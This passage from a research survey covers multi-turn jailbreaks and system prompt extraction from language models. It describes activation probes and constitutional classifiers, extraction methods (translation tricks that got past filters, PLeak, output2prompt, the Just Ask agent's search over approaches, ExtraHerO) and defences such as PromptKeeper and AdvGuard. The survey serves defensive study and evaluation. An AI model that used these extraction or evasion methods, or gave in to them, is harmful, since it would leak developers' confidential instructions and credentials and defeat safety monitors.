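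All these detectors stop at the end of a session, so they can't detect a goal that an attacker has split across several sessions. *Magnet* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary computer security, where analysts have long looked for attacks spread over extended periods. It describes CSTM-Bench as one attempt to carry forward a compressed memory of earlier sessions. Such a memory still works only if the defender can link the sessions.

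### What a detector can see inside the model

A developer with access to a model's activations can look for harmful intent there instead of in the text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examines how activations change during a conversation. Husieva and Alvarez ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three open models. They recorded activations at the end of the attacker's message and subtracted the average for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, and a new conversation's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

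They measured each direction by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Separation was weak in the early turns and much better in the middle and late ones. Removing the history or pasting the whole conversation into one message generally made separation worse, so a developer would need to test a detector separately on conversations compressed into a single prompt.

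This suggests that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by hiding the harm from the model. The harmfulness direction was only weakly related to a second direction, which separated successful attacks from failed ones and served as a rough proxy for refusal. A model could therefore represent a conversation as harmful and still comply, and a monitor could look for that representation. But harm is still hard to detect in the early turns, and a direction learned from one attack worked less well on others, especially when X-Teaming was involved.

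The separation may also rise just because late messages are more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez mention. They derived their best direction from final turns, so it would naturally work best near the end. Their results are correlations, and they didn't test a defence.

Two other studies seem to conflict with this, but both used single prompts to define harmful and harmless. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found that the model's signals for its own final reply moved towards the harmless region as Crescendo went on, and Chen and colleagues found a similar drift in many-shot prompts. A detector built from single prompts may miss a signal that a detector trained on conversations would find.

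### Classifiers that judge a reply in context

A monitor can stop a jailbreak by recognizing the harmful reply, even if it doesn't recognize the attacker's plan. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, so it can stop a many-shot attack however many examples the prompt contains.

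But some replies look harmless by themselves. If the quiz player asks "Is it nutmeg?" and the assistant answers "Yes, well done", a classifier that sees only the answer can't tell that the assistant gave away the secret. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers exploited this by having the model reply in coded language. Attackers also got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through a long, harmless text. Such tricks can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one of these attacks and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

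Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the growing reply together with the conversation that led to it. This cost 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce the cost, they first added a cheap classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that the model has already computed. At each token, the probe calculates

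p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. This takes several orders of magnitude less computing per token than running even a small language model.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply before it is finished. A harmful answer often begins with a harmless introduction, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that introduction a high harmfulness score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't block a reply.

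Red-teamers then tried to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the system answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real queries refused |
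|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the improvement in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would uncover between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models. No red-teamer found an attack on the final system that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found such attacks on the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

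Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with 0.38% for the system described in 2025. Most of that drop doesn't come from judging replies in context, since their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did, so scientific researchers may see more refusals than average.

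These classifiers cover a narrow set of dangers. The tests don't show how well the same design would catch fraud or harassment, where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear.

### What the companies' own tests cover

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run on the model without its production classifiers. The first uses a fixed set of attack prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat older GPT models, which partly explains the older models' lower scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data.

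The second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI allows them n attempts, and the model passes only if none of the attempts obtains harmful help. This standard is demanding because each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from those in its training. OpenAI reports that the model also refuses fewer harmless requests, so its extra resistance doesn't seem to come from refusing more requests overall.

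The card also covers difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI tested these with an added safeguard, safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. This is a step towards monitoring across sessions, though these users aren't necessarily trying to jailbreak the model. In production, OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for misuse after the fact. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse.

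Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. In its broader safety tests, which cover its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt helped, which is some evidence that prompt-level defences are still useful on current models.

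The newest figures here for a Google model come from outside the company. X-Teaming's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 63.5% when Wei and colleagues continued failed attacks from shortened histories. This figure can't be compared directly with the OpenAI or Anthropic results.

Anthropic's statement also depends on what counts as critical. When it redeployed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, along with a list of the cyber harms that its classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. A model can therefore have jailbreaks but no critical ones. SecurityWeek reported a related dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots, and Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance.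 A judge like Llama Guard, which only labels text safe or unsafe, could count a model's reply as a successful attack even if it met neither condition.

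## How system prompts are extracted

Classifiers that look for harmful content are little help against system prompt extraction. If a customer gets Larkfield's assistant to recite its refund rules, the reply contains nothing harmful, but it reveals information the shop wanted to keep private.

### Why a model can reveal its instructions

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, write an application's answer to a query q as

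fₚ(q) = LM(p, q)

where p is the secret prompt and LM is the language model. The prompt is therefore an input to every answer, which exposes it in two ways. The model can copy from p just as it copies from anything else in its context window. (An assistant that couldn't copy would be unable to quote the shop's returns policy.) The answers also depend on p, so they carry information about it even when the model never quotes it. Larkfield could remove that information only by writing a system prompt that changed nothing.

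### Asking directly or in disguise

Asking the model for its system prompt is the extraction method that needs the least access. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a special case of prompt injection, and cite Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) among earlier work. They wrote five requests by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and sent each one in a new conversation. When GPT-4 was the target, they used only the 15 most effective requests to save money.

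"Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models" tested 11 models, using prompts from three public collections as the secret system prompts. It counted a prompt as approximately extracted if the attacker's guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. The share of prompts extracted ranged from 67.9% on Alpaca-7B to 95.2% on Llama-2-chat-70B, with GPT-4 at 86.0%. Five of the models had markers separating the system prompt from the user's message, but each still leaked at least 86% of its prompts. More capable models leaked slightly more often, but the correlation was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 11 models.

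These rates are for an easy case, because nobody had told the models to keep the prompts secret and many of the prompts were short. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, ran a simple attack on prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack did worse at each higher level. The top two levels also included defences, so length and structure don't explain the whole decline.

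If a plain request fails, the attacker can disguise it, for example by making it in another language. Microsoft's Bing Chat was told not to discuss its instructions, and a request in English failed. Zhang and colleagues sent the same request in Japanese, translated the reply back into English and got what appeared to be the prompt. They think Bing Chat had a filter that checked for the prompt's exact wording, which a Japanese translation would not contain.

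### Stand-in models and reconstruction

An attacker can also automate the search for effective queries, using an open model that stands in for the real target. PLeak (2024) takes this approach, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Just Ask*.

Reconstruction means inferring a system prompt's rules from the model's answers, without getting the model to quote anything. Suppose several Larkfield customers ask for refunds of different sizes, and the assistant pays those up to £50 and passes the rest to a manager. Someone who saw all the answers could infer the rule. But they couldn't recover its wording or learn about rules that the requests hadn't triggered.

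Output2prompt automates this inference with an inversion model, which infers a service's prompt from its answers. Li and colleagues tested it on answers to four fixed questions that drew out a description of the service, so the answers weren't quite typical of everyday use.

Token probabilities reveal more about a hidden prompt than finished answers do. An answer shows only one token at each position, but the model calculates a probability for every token it could have written there, and the prompt influences all of these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite *Language Model Inversion* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) as showing that an inversion model can recover a prompt from them. This requires a service that discloses the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't.

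### Agents that choose their own questions

*Just Ask* hands the questioning to a coding agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. Zheng and colleagues gave the agent 14 approaches that take one message and 14 that take several turns. It has up to 20 attempts per target and picks the approach s with the highest value of

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ)

- r̄ₛ is the share of attempts with that approach that have worked.
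- nₛ is the number of those attempts.
- N is the total number of attempts.
- c is a constant, here √2, that sets how strongly the agent favours approaches it has rarely tried.

Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. An approach that worked in three of its six uses scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. An approach that failed the only time the agent used it scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries it again. The list of approaches is fixed and only the agent's choice among them changes, although Zheng and colleagues call the system "self-evolving".

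One test compared four extraction methods on a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, allowing three attempts per method. The scores measure how similar the embeddings of the real and extracted prompts are, and identical texts score 1.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon (a fixed set of handwritten requests) | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
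| A trained inversion model | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
| *Just Ask* | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

The handwritten requests did much better than the agent on two of the models and about equally well on a third. The agent did better only on GPT-4o, though the agent's scores varied least from model to model.

The *Just Ask* agent's advantage depends on having more attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 0.756 with three attempts, 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten, while an agent that made only a plain request scored about 0.80 however many times it tried. An agent that chose among the approaches at random also reached 0.867, but needed ten attempts. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the approach, and the formula mainly made the search faster.

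Li and colleagues designed a method, ExtraHerO, for applications that hide most of what the model writes. An agent that operates a phone, for instance, may show the user its taps and typing but none of its reasoning. ExtraHerO starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, a list of tools and an output format. It works through the template one part at a time, using the parts it has recovered to write the next question. Some attacks also get the model to disclose a little more each turn.

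### How researchers score an extraction

Zhang and colleagues use two measures based on wording. An exact match requires every sentence of the real prompt to appear in the guess. Their approximate match finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts (other tokens may come in between), and requires

length of that sequence / length of the real prompt ≥ 90%

Suppose one of Larkfield's real instructions is "Refuse any refund above £50 unless a manager has approved it", and that each of its 11 words is one token.

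| Guess | Exact match | Words in order | Same meaning | A £70 refund with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any refund above £50 unless a manager has approved it. | Yes | 100% | Yes | Refused |
| A manager must approve refunds over £50. | No | 18% | Yes | Refused |
| Refuse any refund above £500 unless a manager has approved it. | No | 91% | No | Paid |

The paraphrase in the second row fails both wording tests, although a rival who copied it would have a working refund policy. The guess in the third row passes the approximate-match test, but the only important number in it is wrong.

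Li and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the original prompt tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings. They compared two other versions with the original using ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. A version that told the agent to refuse to do those things scored 84 out of 100, while a correct paraphrase scored 27.

They therefore prefer to compare whole texts by meaning, and also check how many of the real prompt's key terms the guess contains. They tested six attacks on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts. These are the averages for four of them:

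| Attack | Word overlap (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 11.3% | 49.8% | 16.5% |
| output2prompt | 0.2% | 41.0% | 0.3% |
| PRSA, which infers a prompt from the style and content of replies | 0.7% | 62.6% | 4.8% |
| ExtraHerO | 5.0% | 75.1% | 30.9% |

Direct requests rank first by word overlap and third by meaning. Their similarity scores also varied widely, which an average doesn't show. The standard deviation was 34 points, compared with about 10 for ExtraHerO, so direct requests probably recovered some prompts almost completely and others hardly at all.

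Scores for similarity of meaning can also mislead. One prompt in the study described a warehouse stock assistant's tools, decision steps and report format for replies. An attack that asked the model to continue a partial prompt got back a nearly empty report, in which the assistant said it had no information to give. That reply scored 82.9% for meaning, almost as high as the 85.2% for ExtraHerO's extraction, which got the tools and steps right. ExtraHerO's extraction also listed duties that weren't in the real prompt, such as checking suppliers' reliability, but it still scored 100% for key terms because that measure doesn't penalize additions.

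A more practical test is to run the extracted prompt and compare its answers with those of the original service. The result depends on which questions are asked. For example, if every test question about Larkfield's refunds involved less than £50, the guess with the £500 limit would pass.

Li and colleagues also measure how much the extracted prompt helps an attacker by comparing the success rates of a later prompt injection with and without the extracted text. Even for the weakest extraction method, the success rate was 6.67 percentage points higher with the text. But on chatbots they also worded the injected command differently in the two conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

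### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

All these scores require the real prompt, which an attacker doesn't have. When asked for its instructions, a language model can invent convincing ones. Attackers usually check for this by asking many times in separate conversations and seeing whether the answers agree, since invented instructions would probably vary.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a confidence score. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions from prompts they knew. It reads one extraction eᵢ alongside the other extractions of the same prompt, and its prediction f is the share of the real prompt that eᵢ contains. The order of the other extractions could affect the prediction, so they average over different orders π:

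P(eᵢ) = E_π[f(eᵢ | π(eⱼ, j ≠ i))]

The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest P. When P was above 90%, more than 90% of the guesses were correct on every reported model except Alpaca-7B, where 80% were correct.

Agreement between answers shows that they have a common cause, but that cause may not be the hidden prompt. Within a single conversation, a model may repeat something it made up earlier because that text is still in its context. Using separate conversations rules this out, but the model's training and tendencies are the same in each one and could still lead it to make up the same answer.

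Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt through several languages and got the same text each time. Compared with a version Anthropic had published, the text had one extra sentence and lacked three others. They suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, which is plausible. But all three missing sentences were about sensitive matters, such as stereotypes and controversial topics. The model might have left them out in every language, so the matching results don't prove that the extracted text is complete.

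An attacker can also check a guessed prompt by giving it to other models and comparing their answers with the service's. Zhang and colleagues used this method to identify which of six models was behind a service, and were right for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The best check is to compare the guess with an independent copy of the prompt, from the company or from the software's code.

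### Did *Just Ask* recover the prompts?

Zheng and colleagues report "full or near-complete" recovery from all 41 commercial models they tested. For 33 of them, a single request asking the model to describe itself was enough. But for most of the 41 models, the researchers had no real prompt to compare with. They counted an extraction as a success if the average of two similarity scores was at least 0.7. One score compared repeated attempts with the same approach, and the other compared attempts with different approaches. The success rate falls from 100% at that threshold to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

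By the paper's own grading, the results are much less impressive than the headline. Only xAI's Grok gave the actual text of its prompt. 29% of the extractions were graded as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% as weak, meaning they contained basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

It isn't clear that most of these models had a hidden prompt to extract. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and developers normally supply the system prompt themselves. A model without one can still describe how it was trained to behave, and it will probably give much the same description each time. Zheng and colleagues' worked example has this problem. A model twice describes itself as helpful, safe and truthful, in different words, and the similarity of 0.891 between the descriptions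 counts as a successful extraction.

Some answers were also wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on how the agent asked. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on other models' output. If so, at least part of what the agent extracted came from training rather than from a hidden prompt.

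Their best evidence comes from systems whose prompts are available elsewhere. The similarity was 0.89 for Grok, whose prompt xAI had published, and 0.94 for part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose prompts others had recovered from its software. It was lower for two coding tools with public source code, at 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI. These results show that an agent can extract a good deal from a system that does have a hidden prompt.

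Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement across attempts and similarity to the real prompt. This supports using agreement to judge an extraction when the model has a system prompt, but it doesn't show that agreement can reveal when the model has none.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker. The study cites explicit priority statements in 91% of the extractions as a sign that they are genuine, but its full results mark a priority order for only 12 of the 41 models. The researchers also tested four models with known prompts, but they had built those prompts from their own earlier extractions. A model's usual description of itself would already resemble such a prompt, so the average similarity of 0.72 without any defence may overstate how well the extraction worked.

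*Just Ask* therefore shows that models readily describe their rules, and that some deployed products disclose most of their instructions. It doesn't establish that nearly complete system prompts were recovered from 41 models.

### Custom GPTs and planted secrets

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. A 2025 survey by Ogundoyin and colleagues, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, examined 14,904 of them and found 92.2% vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Only role-play attacks worked on more. Since all custom GPTs run on one company's models, a single weakness in a model could account for thousands of the vulnerable GPTs. The figure measures how exposed these applications were in 2025 and is weak evidence about other companies' models.

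Nevan, a November 2026 study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, compares models instead. It planted a secret code in each model's system prompt, so that a real extraction could be told apart from an invented prompt. The code was a random string of 16 letters and digits with about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a model that outputs the right one must have taken it from the prompt. The system prompt told the model never to reveal the code in any form, including translations and riddles. The AI agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and was steered by a researcher. The test software hid the code from the agent and reported only whether each attempt had worked.

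The study covered the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on October 6, 2026, excluding duplicates. Of these, 296 revealed the code, 50 did not, and 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio. The success rate was 82% across all 363 models and 86% across those that could be tested.

Seven simple techniques, prepared in advance, worked on 234 of the 296 models. The first, a request to translate the instructions into French, worked on 116. The agent then ran alone for about five and a half hours and added 59 more. The agent tried the French request first on every model and moved on from a model once it had its code, so the high count for French doesn't show that it works better than other languages.

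The 50 models that kept the secret include the newest main models from several leading companies.

| Company | Some models that revealed the code | Some models that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
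| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

The researcher and the agent held about 2,700 more conversations with this last group, using methods that ranged from invented languages to fake tool results, and got one more code. The "eight in ten" figure counts every model equally, including small role-play models and old versions, so it is a poor guide to how the newest leading models behave. Newer models don't always keep the code secret, however. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both revealed it, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although the earlier GPT-5 didn't.

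Failing to extract the code is also weaker evidence than succeeding, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress, because an untried technique might still work. The test counted only exact copies of the code, so it missed partial leaks and leaks in another form. The code also had no stated purpose. A model might be less likely to reveal a string if the prompt called it a customer's password, or more likely if it were an ordinary refund rule that the assistant applies all day.

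## What a leaked system prompt reveals and how to protect it

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the developer put in it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined what real leaks contain. They picked 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and sent them extraction requests collected from public security communities. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm an apparent leak. Otherwise, they accepted it if the same request produced consistent text in at least seven of ten tries and two researchers agreed. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked.

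| What the leaked prompts contained | Share of leaking applications | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | 100% | Copy the product |
| Tool names, workflow steps and parameters | 5.1% | Look for tools to misuse |
| Private documents | 4.7% | Read or publish them |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | Contact or impersonate the developer |
| Credentials, such as API keys | 1.6% | Use the developer's accounts |
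| Rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections | 0.8% | Design attacks that avoid the rules |

The most common harm from a leaked prompt is copied work, but leaked credentials cause the most immediate harm. A popular travel planner kept the key to its mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak. By the study's percentages, about 17 applications exposed credentials of some kind.

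A leaked prompt can also help attackers plan later attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, where attackers could use what the prompt revealed to make a web-reading tool send out private configuration files. The tool was already poorly protected, and the leak made that weakness easier to exploit.

### The dispute over secrecy

OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security, includes prompt leakage in its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, it advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It also advises them to keep credentials out of the prompt and have ordinary software enforce permissions. On this view, a leak mostly exposes mistakes the developer had already made.

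One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that an attacker who learned the limit could get around it, but that would only work if the bank relied on the model to enforce the limit instead of having the payment system check every transfer.

Other researchers treat prompts as property. *PSM* (2025) points to marketplaces where people sell prompts, which give attackers a financial reason to extract them. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) argue that a prompt is often a bigger competitive advantage than the model, since rivals can use the same model. When Zhang and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not secrets", they are warning that prompts leak easily, and they also call for better defences.

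The two sides mostly focus on different parts of the prompt. A developer can move a key or a permission check into other software, but the model has to read the instructions that make it good at its job. OWASP's advice doesn't protect those instructions from copying. Secrecy doesn't fully protect them either because, as OWASP notes, people can work out many of an application's rules by using it. It's also unclear how much a stolen prompt is worth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores measure similarity to the original, not whether the extracted text would help someone clone the application.

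### What published prompts show

Some companies publish their own prompts. In August 2024, Anthropic published the prompts for three Claude models in its chat apps and promised to keep them up to date (Willison, 2024). xAI followed in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI wanted the public to be able to comment on every change. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the published text as mainly technical instructions for handling requests. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI have public source code, which includes their prompts.

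The companies' published prompts aren't always complete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes the version of the core prompt that some chats use when web search is off, but not the versions that other chats use. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic replies from Grok partly on an instruction that Willison couldn't find in the history of its published prompts.

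These examples show that a widely used product can survive the publication of much of its prompt. They are weaker evidence that a small developer's product would, because Anthropic and xAI sell access to models that rivals can't copy from a prompt. Someone who sells a writing assistant built on another company's model may have little to protect besides the prompt.

### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

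The easiest protection is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to keep its instructions private. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such instructions were effective, but only against handwritten requests for the exact text. Jiang and colleagues got much worse results on two small open models, where the instruction worked against 18% of deliberate extraction requests. It never worked against output2prompt, which infers the prompt from answers to ordinary questions.

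Evidence from real applications is also discouraging. In Yang and colleagues' study, about 52% of the applications that leaked, or roughly 553, had instructions of this kind. Nobody knows how many of the 136 that didn't leak had them, but even if all of them did, about 80% of the applications with such an instruction would still have leaked.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They measured

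D = A_def / (A_def + A_query)

where A_def is the average attention on the protective instruction and A_query is the average attention on the attacker's request. D tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first word of the reply. This fits the idea that the request crowds out the instruction, but it's a correlation. The model may have paid less attention to the instruction because it was already going to comply.

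How well an instruction works also depends on the model. Several of the newest leading models followed an instruction to protect a planted code through thousands of conversations. A developer should probably include such an instruction, since adding it takes almost no effort, but shouldn't put anything in the prompt that would cause serious harm if the instruction failed.

### Checking the reply with PromptKeeper

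A developer can also check each reply for leaks before the user sees it. A filter that looks for the prompt's exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. PromptKeeper instead tests statistically whether the prompt influenced the reply.

The test starts with the reply's average log-probability:

M = (1/n) Σ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the system prompt, q is the user's question, rᵢ is the reply's i-th token and n is its number of tokens. The model already calculates these probabilities as it writes, so the test adds little computation.

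Before the service goes live, the developer collects values of M for replies written with the prompt and for replies written without it. This gives two probability curves, g_with and g_without. For each new reply, PromptKeeper calculates

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

and lets the reply through if Λ is below a cut-off c. If the curves have heights of 0.6 and 0.2 at the reply's value of M, for instance, Λ is 3. With a cut-off of 0.5, PromptKeeper would treat that reply as a leak. The developer sets c by choosing α, the share of leaking replies that the test may wrongly pass. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 5%.

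When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the reply and generates another from a dummy prompt, which has the same length and form as the real one but contains only generic instructions. It does this instead of refusing because a refusal can itself reveal information. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant whose prompt limited drafts to 100 words. They repeatedly asked the assistant to repeat a sentence stating the limit, with a different guess each time. A version that only blocked leaks returned no reply only when the guess was close to 100, which revealed the limit. The full version repeated the sentence whatever the guess, so the attacker learned nothing.

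They tested PromptKeeper with 79 real prompts from the GPT Store. These are the average similarities between the real prompt and what the attacker obtained from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Protection | Deliberate extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 83.0 |

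The last row shows the score when there was nothing to leak. PromptKeeper came very close to that score on deliberate requests for the prompt and fairly close on ordinary questions.

However, useful replies also carry information about the prompt, as when Larkfield's assistant explains that a £70 refund needs a manager's approval. Jiang and colleagues found that replies still followed the prompt well, and that raising α improved this but slightly weakened protection. PromptKeeper also needs a fixed prompt and token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully disclose. If retrieved documents form part of the prompt, the developer would need new curves for each version of the prompt.

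### Replacing the prompt with one that can't be read

Another approach is to replace the readable prompt with trained embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model normally converts each token. A developer with access to the model can train embeddings that need not correspond to any words but make the model behave much as it would with the original prompt. An attacker who asks for the instructions then gets text of little use, because the original wording was never in the model's input.

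ProxyPrompt, published in 2025, works this way. Its developers tested it on 264 combinations of a model and a system prompt, and it protected 94.7% of them, against 42.8% for the next best defence. The replacement also has to reproduce everything the original prompt made the model do. If the training questions never mention a damaged parcel, the replacement may lose the shop's rule about damaged parcels without anyone noticing.

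This method requires access that customers of a closed model usually don't have, but they can use *PSM*, which works without access to the model's internals. It uses a language model to search for a defence that reduces leakage while keeping the prompt useful.

### Spotting coordinated questions with AdvGuard

An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request leaves a pattern across messages. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, use this pattern in a detection system called AdvGuard. AdvGuard reads only the user's messages, so it works with a closed model and doesn't need to know the prompt. It has three stages:

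1. A classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1 for signs of extraction. AdvGuard blocks messages that score above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard compares the embedding of each remaining message with those of earlier messages in the session. It links the message to the most similar one if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the developers set using 10,000 ordinary messages. Linked messages form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A standard test for outliers picks out groups with unusually high scores.
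3. A small neural network examines how the links in those groups are arranged and decides whether the group is an attack. If so, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The third stage exists because ordinary users repeat themselves too. Someone who has an assistant revise a letter many times will produce a large group of similar messages, and the total score can't show how those messages are connected. For example, five messages in a chain, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the one before, score 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and so do four messages that each have a similarity of 0.8 to a fifth. The network can tell these arrangements apart.

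When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary questions. They also tested it against two adaptive attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, on four small open models. The attacks recovered 73% to 95% of the system prompts exactly without protection, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper did about as well in the same test, so AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs less access. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

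However, the second and third stages start only when a group contains 30 messages, and many extractions finish well before that. The *Just Ask* agent makes at most 20 attempts per target, and some models reveal a secret after one request. AdvGuard therefore depends on its first stage to catch short attacks. By itself, that stage caught 69% of attacks in tests with real conversations and at least 95% in tests with other sets of messages. An attacker could also spread requests over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues excluded from their tests.

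False alarms could be a bigger problem in a shop than these results suggest. In the mixed tests, one message in ten was an attack. If only one in a thousand were an attack, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would mean about 34 innocent messages flagged for every real attack. The false-positive rate was zero in some of the tests, so Larkfield would have to measure it on its own customers' messages.

### How the protections hold up on realistic prompts

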